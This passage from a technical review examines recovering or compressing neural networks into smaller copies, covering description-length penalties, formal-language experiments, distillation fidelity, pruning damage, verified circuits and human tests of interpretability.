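In practice they never recovered the weights exactly, even after allowing for these symmetries. Compression often reduced the student's error on new data, but the student's weights first moved towards the teacher's and then away again while that error kept falling, which they call a rebound effect. Falling error on new data is therefore not a reliable sign that a student is approaching the teacher's weights. They suspect that guarantees as strong as those for linear models may not exist for networks. However,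 Expand-and-Cluster has recovered tanh teachers, so the failure can't be due to tanh networks in general.

All these guarantees require a sparse or narrow teacher, and ordinary training doesn't usually produce sparse networks. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci's theorem builds on a 2014 proof by Jain and colleagues that, under similar conditions, hard thresholding achieves an error about as low as that of the best student with s nonzero weights. That result still applies if the teacher is dense, but a low error guarantees the right weights only if some sparse student fits the teacher perfectly.

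When no sparse network fits the teacher exactly, the choice of connections can be arbitrary. For example, a teacher might multiply each of 100 independent inputs by 0.1 and add the results. A student with ten nonzero weights can account for at most 10% of the variation in the teacher's output, and about 17 trillion sets of ten inputs reach that maximum. Chance differences between the queries would determine which set the search returned, so a second search with new queries would probably return a different one.

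## Counting bits instead of weights

The L0 penalty counts a network's nonzero weights and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, but a single small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits. For example, the binary fraction 0.01101001 (0.41015625 in decimal) can store a table of whether each number from 0 to 7 has an odd number of ones in binary, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To look up the answer for 4, a network can multiply this weight by 2⁴ to get 6.5625, drop the whole part, double the rest to get 1.125, and round down to 1. A weight that stored 1,000 answers this way would still add only 1 to the L0 count and less than 1 to the L1 sum.

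*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) calls this "smuggling" and points out that one weight could in principle store an entire training corpus. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) concedes that gradient descent would probably never reach such a weight. A 32-bit weight also has room for at most 32 yes-or-no answers. A milder form of smuggling is more plausible, in which many weights have very specific values that fit accidents in the training data.

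### Bits for the network and bits for the data

Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, scores a network by the length of a message that describes the data with the network's help:

|H| + |D:H|

|H| is the number of bits it takes to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the network. If the network gives a probability of q to the symbol that actually comes next, that symbol costs −log₂q bits. This is 0 bits for q = 1, 1 bit for q = 1/2 and 3 bits for q = 1/8. The sum over all the data is the usual training error for networks that output probabilities, so |H| takes the place of the penalty λ·C(S). Both terms are in bits, so there is no λ to choose.

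In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) write each weight as a fraction. One bit gives the sign. The numerator and denominator are each written as a 1 for every binary digit in the number, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. A number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits.

| Weight | Fraction | Sign + numerator + denominator | Total bits |
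|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 + 3 + 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 + 3 + 9 | 13 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 1 + 15 + 3 | 19 |
| 0.41015625 | 105/256 | 1 + 15 + 19 | 35 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 + 23 + 33 | 57 |

Abudy and colleagues use the weights 1/10 and 1117/50,000 (0.02234) to show how the fraction code differs from ordinary penalties. The L1 penalty is more than four times as large for 1/10 as for 1117/50,000, but the fraction code encodes 1/10 in less than a quarter as many bits.

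A weight that stores a table of yes-or-no answers takes about four bits per answer. If the network would otherwise give each answer a probability of 1/2, a stored answer saves one bit every time its question appears in the data. Storing the table therefore reduces the total number of bits only if its questions appear more than about four times each on average.

### A recovered network that counts

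Lan, Geyer and colleagues used this score to search for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and some of its connections carry a unit's value to the next step, which gives it a memory. Besides the weights, |H| covers the number of units, their connections and their activation functions. For example, a linear unit adds no extra bits, while a ReLU adds 4 and a step function adds 8.

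The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In the training strings, each a had a 30% chance of being the last a.

The search used a genetic algorithm that started from 125,000 random networks, split into separate groups. It repeatedly picked two networks from a group, deleted the one with the worse score and added an altered copy of the other. An alteration could add or remove a unit or connection, change an activation function, or change the numerator or denominator of a weight.

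From 500 strings, none with n above 22, the search found a network with a single hidden unit, which acts as a counter. Each a raises it by 1 and each b lowers it by 1. The network has one output for each possible next symbol. To get probabilities, negative outputs become zero and the rest are divided by their sum. On the string aabb, the network works like this:

| Symbol read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for end | Prediction |
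|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | End |

The output for the end symbol never changes. It gets almost none of the probability while another output is positive, and all of it once the other two are zero or below. The same steps work for any n, so Lan, Geyer and colleagues could prove that the network's probabilities are correct to within 10⁻⁶ for every string in the language. They also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, and none predicted all the predictable symbols correctly.

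For the language aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, the search found a network with one counter, although separate counters for the a's and b's would seem natural. If a teacher used two counters, a student found this way could match its outputs while computing them differently.

The search failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested strings with two kinds of bracket, such as ([]) but not ([)]. A counter is enough for one kind of bracket (Dyck-1), but Dyck-2 requires remembering the order in which brackets opened. Lan, Geyer and colleagues built a network by hand that stores this order in a single integer. Each opening bracket multiplies the integer by 3 and adds 1 or 2, depending on the kind of bracket, and each closing bracket undoes this. The hand-built network scored 147,804 bits in total, and the best network from the search scored 148,497. Because the correct network had the better (lower) score, the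 failure came from the search rather than the objective.

### Starting from a correct network

Later experiments tested the objective separately from the search by starting with a network known to be correct and checking whether each penalty would keep it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir built an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, that handles aⁿbⁿ perfectly. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, the best of which first failed at n = 73.

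The two LSTMs had almost the same training error, so the difference in their total loss came mostly from the penalty. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the lowest total loss found near the hand-built network was 250, against 16.7 near the trained one. The hand-built network has a high L1 penalty because it uses large weights, such as 127, to hold its internal gates fully open or shut. A weight of 127 takes only 19 bits to describe, and with description length as the penalty, the hand-built network had the lower loss, 3,920 against 5,880. The comparison covers only a two-dimensional slice of the weights around each network, so better networks may exist elsewhere under any of the penalties.

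Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they put a correct network into the starting population of a genetic search and ran the search on 500 training strings under different penalties. The table gives the size of the selected networks and their test gap. The test gap is how far a network's loss in bits on test strings exceeds the lowest possible average loss, calculated from the grammar.

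| Language | Starting network | Description length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits, 0.1% | 460 bits, 0.2% | 600 bits, 11.4% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits, 0.0% | 366 bits, 0.1% | 602 bits, 3.2% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 bits | 113 bits, 0.1% | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% |
| Additions | 967 bits | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,268 bits, 1.0% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% |
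| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |

The L1 and L2 networks fitted the training strings better than the correct networks did, so they had learned chance patterns in the sample. In four of the six languages, no choice of λ would have put the correct network ahead of the one selected under L1, because the selected network had both a lower training error and a lower sum of absolute weights. In the other two, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, the correct network would have scored better with λ above about 3 and 13, respectively.

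The results for description length are less impressive on the first three languages, because their starting networks came from earlier searches that used the same score. The other three starting networks were built by hand, and the search cut their size by 44% to 55%, with no loss of accuracy on the additions.

On Dyck-2, the smaller network predicted the training strings slightly worse than the one it replaced, which added about 9 bits to their encoded length. It still had the lower total because the network itself took 252 fewer bits to encode. At that rate, the added length would cancel the saving at about 14,400 strings, and with more data the original would have the lower total. The toy English network gave zero probability to a continuation that the grammar allows. This would make its test loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced zeros with a tiny probability before scoring.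 The Dyck test strings had at most ten symbols, so they could not reveal errors on deeply nested brackets.

In a second experiment, the search could change weights and biases but not units or connections. Minimizing description length then shrank the Dyck-2 network to 490 bits with no measurable loss. L1 and L2 did much less harm on the simplest languages, with gaps of at most 0.2% on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but L2 still produced a gap of 39.3% on toy English.

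A third experiment applied gradient descent, without description length, to correct networks for three languages, and all of them got worse. On Dyck-1, the gap grew from 0.8% to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. Abudy and colleagues tried only λ = 1 here, and both penalties also raised the training error, so weaker penalties might have done less damage.

### Making the score trainable

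Gradient descent cannot minimise the length of the fraction code because tiny changes in a weight make that length jump. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001, or 1001/10,000, lengthens its code from 13 bits to 51. Abudy and colleagues ran their genetic searches on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks were small. Their gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer.

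The result also depends on the encoding. Researchers have to choose which functions the search can use and how many bits each one takes, for example that a step function takes twice as many bits as a ReLU. For Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues let the search use a unit that computes remainders after division by 3, which the hand-built network needed. Without that unit, the network with the shortest description might look quite different.

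The simplest trainable substitute for description length is the number of nonzero weights, or L0 count. Barth and von Petersenn (2025) argue in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets* that any more efficient code for the weights must itself be described, and that this regress ends only when every weight gets the same number of bits. The description length is then proportional to the L0 count. Fixing the number of bits per weight also limits how much information can be hidden in each one.

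*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) develops a description length for transformers that gradient descent can minimise. The method gives each weight a range of plausible values, and counts more bits the more that range differs from a few peaks shared by many weights. Weights therefore take few bits if they cluster around common values or if their exact value doesn't matter.

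They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s. Training from weights set by hand produced a network of about 870 bits that was right on every test sequence longer than the training ones. Training from random weights produced a network of 2.8 million bits that was right on only 60.4% of them, barely better than the 56.4% from training without the penalty. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly. In a simpler network with the same problem, Shaw and colleagues found that the shared peaks had merged into one, which removes the reward for clustering. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, an earlier paper, had also found that variational methods like this one compressed surprisingly badly.

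Ordinary penalties also have some theoretical support. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store every weight with the same fixed precision. Every nonzero weight then has a minimum size, so a small sum of weight sizes limits the number of nonzero weights. Each of these holds only a few bits in its value, plus the bits that specify its position. Musat proves that, for complex functions, the smallest possible sum of weight sizes grows in proportion to K/log₂K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the function. This does not contradict the experiments with formal languages, because they used small networks and fractions of any precision. The theorem also concerns the best possible network, which training may not find.

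### Data from a teacher

The networks in the formal-language experiments learned from strings sampled from a grammar, not from a trained teacher. A teacher can return its full probabilities for the next symbol, so a student that matches them has no sampling noise to fit, at least on the queries. L1 and L2 might therefore do less badly than they did on 500 random strings.

The number of queries, n, would also set the strength of the size penalty. Dividing the total score by n gives the average error plus |H|/n, so using description length amounts to setting λ = 1/n. An experimenter who can query a teacher without limit chooses n, and therefore how many bits a given improvement in fidelity can add to the network.

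*Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part I* (2017) notes that a teacher's answers include its mistakes. Suppose the teacher is the trained LSTM that first fails on aⁿbⁿ at n = 73. If the queries stop at n = 50, a short network with a perfect counter matches the teacher's prediction of where every string ends, but it will be right at n = 73, where the teacher is wrong. If the queries include longer strings, the teacher's mistakes lengthen the description, because it needs either more bits to encode the faulty answers or extra units in the student to reproduce them. If the student gives each faulty answer a probability of 1/1,000, each one adds about 10 bits. If the extra units would take 60 bits, including them gives a shorter description once the queries contain seven such mistakes. With fewer, the shortest description leaves the fault out, which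 suits someone looking for the rule of the language but not someone studying the teacher.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher to measure a student's description length. At each training step, the student generates candidate examples and the teacher selects one, so that the selected examples follow the teacher's probabilities. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected. This takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so it takes few bits when they agree. Anyone with the code, the student's starting weights and the training settings can repeat the training and get exactly the same student. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures code length from the same divergence.

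The method can handle language models with billions of weights, but it describes only the student, so the code omits any behaviour of the teacher that the student failed to learn. Qiu and colleagues also found that, at equal accuracy, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones. Such a code is a short set of instructions for training a network, and the resulting network can still have far too many parts for a person to inspect.

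## How much fidelity is lost as the copy shrinks

If no small network matches the teacher exactly, each reduction in the student's size loses some fidelity. The amount lost depends on the teacher's function, whether training finds the best student of each size, and how the experimenter measures the mismatch.

### Measuring the mismatch

For classifiers, the usual measures are squared logit error, label agreement and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single input, the KL divergence is

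KL = Σ p·ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a class, q is the student's, and the sum covers all the classes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

These measures can rank students differently. Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

| Student's logits | Squared logit error, summed | KL divergence | Same label as the teacher? |
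|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 12 | 0 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 0.61 | 0.12 | No |

The last student has the lowest logit error but is the only one to choose the wrong class. The first student has the highest logit error, although its probabilities are exactly right.

Averages can also hide rare failures. One student might be wrong by 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs, and another wrong by 1 on a single input and exact on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 0.0001, but their worst-case errors are 0.01 and 1. Testing can only give a lower limit for the worst-case error, because the error may be larger on an untested input. Error on inputs unlike the queries has to be tested separately, since students that overfit their queries can do well on digits and badly on pictures of clothing.

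### Sharp bends and gradual curves

To see how small a copy can be, an experimenter can find the best student of each size and plot its error against its size. Some teachers give a curve with a sharp bend. Take this teacher, which has three hidden neurons and a direct connection from input to output:

T(x) = 1 − 2x + 4ReLU(x − 1) − 4ReLU(x − 2) + 4ReLU(x − 3)

Suppose a trained network's output zigzags between x = 0 and x = 4, with values of 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 at the whole numbers. A student of the same kind with k neurons has at most k + 1 straight pieces. To keep its worst-case error below 1, the student must be positive at 0, 2 and 4 and negative at 1 and 3, so it must change sign four times. Each straight piece can change sign only once, so the student needs at least four pieces, and therefore at least three neurons. With fewer, its worst-case error is no lower than that of a network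 that always outputs 0.

The function x² has no such threshold. A student with k − 1 neurons and a direct connection can approximate it on the range from −1 to 1 with k straight lines, each joining the points of the curve at the ends of one of k equal parts of the range. The gap between line and curve is largest in the middle of each part, where it is w²/4 for a part of width w. Since w = 2/k, the worst-case error is 1/k².

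| Hidden neurons | Worst-case error for the zigzag | Worst-case error for x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.0025 |

Shifting the lines down slightly would halve the errors for x², but the curve would have the same shape.

The experimenter has to choose λ, the penalty per neuron, differently for the two shapes. For the zigzag, three neurons give the lowest total of worst-case error and penalty for any λ between 0 and 1/3, so the experimenter can try a wide range of values and look for a size that stays the same throughout. For x², nine neurons give the lowest total only if λ is between about 0.0017 and 0.0023, and dividing λ by eight roughly doubles the number of pieces. The experimenter therefore has to set a tolerance first, such as 0.01, and then adjust λ until the search returns the smallest student that meets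 it. That student's neurons depend on the tolerance as much as on the teacher. With ten pieces, they bend at −0.8, −0.6 and so on, although x² is smooth at those points.

The choice of measure can make a sharp bend look gradual. Two neurons can fit part of the zigzag exactly, so the average squared error may start to fall before the third neuron is added, although it reaches zero only with all three.

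### Losses that come from training

A measured curve of fidelity against size can overstate how much is lost by shrinking, because training may not find the best student of a given size. Stanton and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with students that had the same architecture as their teachers, and so could in principle match them exactly. In their easy case, the teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images. Students trained on its answers to enough handwritten characters from a pool of about 700,000 agreed with it on over 99% of test images.

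The result was much worse for ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of test images, even when the queries included 50,000 synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many ways of altering the images. Students taught by an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well.

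Stanton and colleagues also found that students often disagreed with their teachers even on the queries they were trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79% of these queries after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Switching to the Adam optimizer made agreement worse. They next started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Students ended in poor solutions when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture or less, but reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5%. Weights that matched the teacher almost perfectly therefore existed, but training from a random start did not find them.

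Students fail in similar ways on planted teachers, but wider students often succeed there, whereas widening the student had very little effect in the ensemble experiments. A plot of fidelity against size should include a student with the same design as the teacher, because any error in that student comes from the search or the queries.

Later studies found the same gap in other settings. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reports that on small datasets, the students that agreed most with their teachers also gained most from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought student language models' reasoning closer to their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this closeness had little relation to the students' performance.

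The largest follow-up, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. It compared each student with two controls. One started from the same weights as the teacher but learned only from the original data, in a different order. The other learned from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. Students of real teachers often matched their teachers only slightly more closely than the controls did, and in some settings no more closely. The fake teacher frequently produced the most accurate students, so a student's accuracy is poor evidence that it copied its teacher.

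Where real copying did occur, the student's agreement with the teacher rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern because students inherit their teachers' errors. Some of this difference is expected because an accurate control already agrees with the teacher on most inputs the teacher gets right, leaving little room for improvement.

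### Which inputs a pruned network gets wrong

A smaller network tends to lose fidelity mainly on particular inputs. The classic evidence comes from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For every test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer among 30 unpruned ones. All the networks learned from the correct labels, so the experiment doesn't compare a student with its own teacher.

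| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Images whose most common answer changed | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 1,819 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 2,193 | 4.4% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 3,073 | 6.1% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 5,136 | 10.3% |

Fidelity falls gradually as the copy shrinks, and accuracy alone understates the change. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by four percentage points but changed the answer for one image in ten. Storing the weights with 16 bits each barely affected accuracy but changed the answer for 2,019 images. The smaller counts of changed answers probably include some chance differences between groups of networks.

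The affected images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. The participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

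The damage was uneven across classes too. At 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At 30% pruning, the count was 68, but a 5% significance test would flag about 50 classes by chance. Pruning also reduced accuracy more on altered images than on ordinary ones. At 90% pruning, networks were 5% less accurate than unpruned networks on ordinary images, in relative terms, but 40% less accurate on images with grainy noise.

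Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the comparison on text, using eight pruning methods and 30 networks per setting. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The method that generally did the least damage removes the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the error. It changed the following shares of answers for BERT, a transformer, and for a BiLSTM, an older recurrent design:

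| Weights removed | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% | 6% |
| 99% | 28% | 23% |

BERT's losses grow steadily, while the BiLSTM's stay almost flat until somewhere beyond 90%. Across the four datasets Tropeano and colleagues used, the affected texts were generally longer and more complex than the rest.

Some of this damage may come from the pruning method rather than the smaller size. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, and attributes most of their uneven losses to pruning layer by layer, a cause that can be removed, and a smaller part to lost capacity. The ImageNet experiments are less likely to have this problem, because standard implementations of their pruning method leave the first layer intact.

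### Agreement that stops at familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether simplified networks still match the original on new kinds of input (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They trained small transformers on correctly nested strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Attention compares pairs of vectors to determine which earlier symbols to read. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most.

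With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect, so judging the original by the simplified model would underestimate how well it handles new patterns.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues restricted attention to the symbol with the highest weight, instead of using a weighted mixture of symbols. This version matched the original on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so people relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

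The team found similar gaps in transformers trained to complete Java code. The gap was largest when the models predicted names that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention component left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap. All these simplifications used the model's internals and changed one component at a time, so the experiments do not measure how a student trained only on outputs would behave.

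One likely cause is that this kind of simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what matters on unusual inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature of its inputs. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only the two strongest directions of variation were kept, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature with fewer than four.

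More recent evidence comes from distilled models of computer code. Wang cites MetaCompress, a test that alters programs in ways that should not affect their behaviour and compares the student's responses with the teacher's. In up to 62% of cases, the test revealed discrepancies that ordinary accuracy scores did not show.

### Matching the network but missing the target

A student can have high fidelity and still lose what made the teacher useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. He scored the models by R², the share of variation a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

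| Model | Compared with | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear copy of the network | The network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear copy of the network | Actual costs | 0.67 |

The copy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but was worse at predicting costs than a linear model fitted without the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over linear models came from the variation that the copy missed.

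That explains why the copy did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. The network misses 13% of the variation in costs, and the copy's departures from the network account for roughly another 7%. If these two errors were unrelated, they would total about 20%, and the copy would score about 0.80. Its actual score is lower because the errors largely reinforced each other, which a fidelity of 0.92 does not by itself imply.

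Another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on California house prices, shows that fidelity can stay constant while the copy's usefulness changes. He trained the network on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear copy had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. The copy's typical error in predicting prices was clearly larger than the network's in the middle range but smaller in the richest tenth, where the network did badly. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29.

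A copy meant to show how the network behaves should reproduce all of its predictions, including the bad ones. Anyone who hopes to use the copy to find out what the network learned about insurance or house prices also has to test it on real outcomes.

### Removing neurons without changing the outputs

Some neurons can be removed at no cost in fidelity. A ReLU neuron that is off for every valid input contributes nothing. One that is always on computes a weighted sum, so it can be merged with others like it. For two inputs between 0 and 1, for example,

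2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 3ReLU(x₁ + 2) = ReLU(5x₁ + 2x₂ + 8)

because all three neurons are always on. Thiago Serra and colleagues used this idea in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to shrink networks while preserving their outputs.

The difficult part is proving that a neuron never switches. In the first layer, the range of each input is enough to work this out. In deeper layers, the inputs to a neuron depend on each other. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and that a second-layer neuron computes

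ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5)

The two inner neurons are never on together. Their sum is |x|, which is at most 1, so the outer neuron is always off. Considering the inner neurons separately suggests instead that the weighted sum can reach 0.5, because each can reach 1.

Integer programming accounts for such dependencies. It gives each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and adds constraints that link these variables to the weights and activations. A solver then finds the largest and smallest values that each neuron's weighted sum can take over all valid inputs. The solver can rule out many combinations of on and off at once, but in the worst case the number it must check doubles with every neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) acknowledges that solving such problems for every neuron is impractical in large networks.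 Training with an L1 penalty helps by making more neurons stay on or stay off for all valid inputs.

The method needs the network's weights, but someone with only query access to the teacher can still use it to shrink the student without losing any more fidelity.

For ensembles of decision trees, Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that searches for counterexamples:

1. Find a small, reweighted set of the original trees that gives the right answers on a list of inputs.
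2. Use a solver to look for any input on which the reduced ensemble and the original disagree.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and repeat. If the solver proves that there is none, stop.

Two methods from 2026 relax this guarantee to make it more practical. One requires agreement only on inputs that resemble the data. The other also excludes inputs on which the original ensemble has low confidence, so it can remove more trees.

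### Proving agreement over a region

When exact equality is too strict, a proof of near-agreement can be enough. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits whose logits provably stay within a set tolerance of the full network's. They combine the network and the circuit into one larger network in which both receive the same image. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, then checks whether the difference between their logits stays within the tolerance for every input in a region.

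The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the circuit still passes the check. The components are neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the other images. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with a version that checked only sampled inputs.

| Images | Components, sampled check | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Components, with proof | Time, with proof |
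|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the region. The proof required only one to three extra components on average, so its main drawback is that it takes longer than the sampled searches, which took less than a second.

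The proofs cover only small regions around particular images, not all possible photographs. The networks are also small, and Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. In principle the same construction would work for a separately trained student, but the experimenter would need the weights of both networks, since queries alone cannot provide such a proof.

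Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that each output 0 or 1, where the result is 1 when an odd number of them output 1. The first component outputs x₂ and the other two both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is always x₂. Removing both copies of x₁ would leave the result unchanged, but removing any single component changes it. The team also developed a slower method that finds small sets of components whose removal always breaks the circuit. Any working circuit must include at least one component from each set, which gives a lower limit on its size. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

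### When an imperfect copy is enough

Fidelity matters much less if researchers can check every answer from the copy on the original network. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, looked for adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. Integer programming can find these images, but it is slow on networks with many connections, so the team ran it on pruned copies and tested each image it found on the original network.

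The experiments covered 160 problems, using networks with two or four hidden layers that classified digits or clothing. Even copies with 90% of their weights removed and no retraining led to an adversarial input faster than a direct search in 93.5% of the digit problems and 91.2% of the clothing problems. Some of the unretrained copies classified images almost at random, but they were still useful because a bad suggestion wasted only the time needed to test it.

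If an image found by searching the copy also fools the original, it proves that the original has adversarial inputs, whatever the copy's fidelity. But if the search finds nothing, the original may still have adversarial inputs, and Pham and colleagues note that this can happen even when the solver has searched the copy completely.

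## Whether people can understand the recovered network

A successful search gives the experimenter a list of weights. The list may be far shorter than the teacher's, but it explains something only if a person can make sense of it. There are at least three ways to test this:

- Can the person work out the network's output for a given input by hand?
- Can the person state the network's algorithm as a rule in words, a formula or a short program?
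- Can the person predict which new inputs the network will get wrong?

Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anyone with a calculator can run the six-neuron version of |x| on an input of 3 and get 3 without noticing that it computes the absolute value. Someone who knows that a network picks the smaller of two numbers can predict nearly all of its outputs without seeing its weights, but can't say which inputs it gets wrong. A person can pass all three tests with the one-counter network for aⁿbⁿ, because it is easy to run by hand, works by counting, and has a proven limit on its error for every string.

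### Running a small network by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people on three kinds of model: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a single weighted sum turned into a probability) and a small ReLU network. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two, they followed a worksheet through the calculation, one multiplication or addition at a time, to a yes or no answer. They then saw a slightly different input and had to give the model's new answer. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no space to redo them.

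The results cover the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and reported that they had tried. Guessing would give 50% on either question.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues concluded that people could run the network by hand but could not tell how it would respond to a change. The 54% is not significantly better than guessing after a strict correction for 28 statistical tests. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.03, so participants may have done slightly better than chance.

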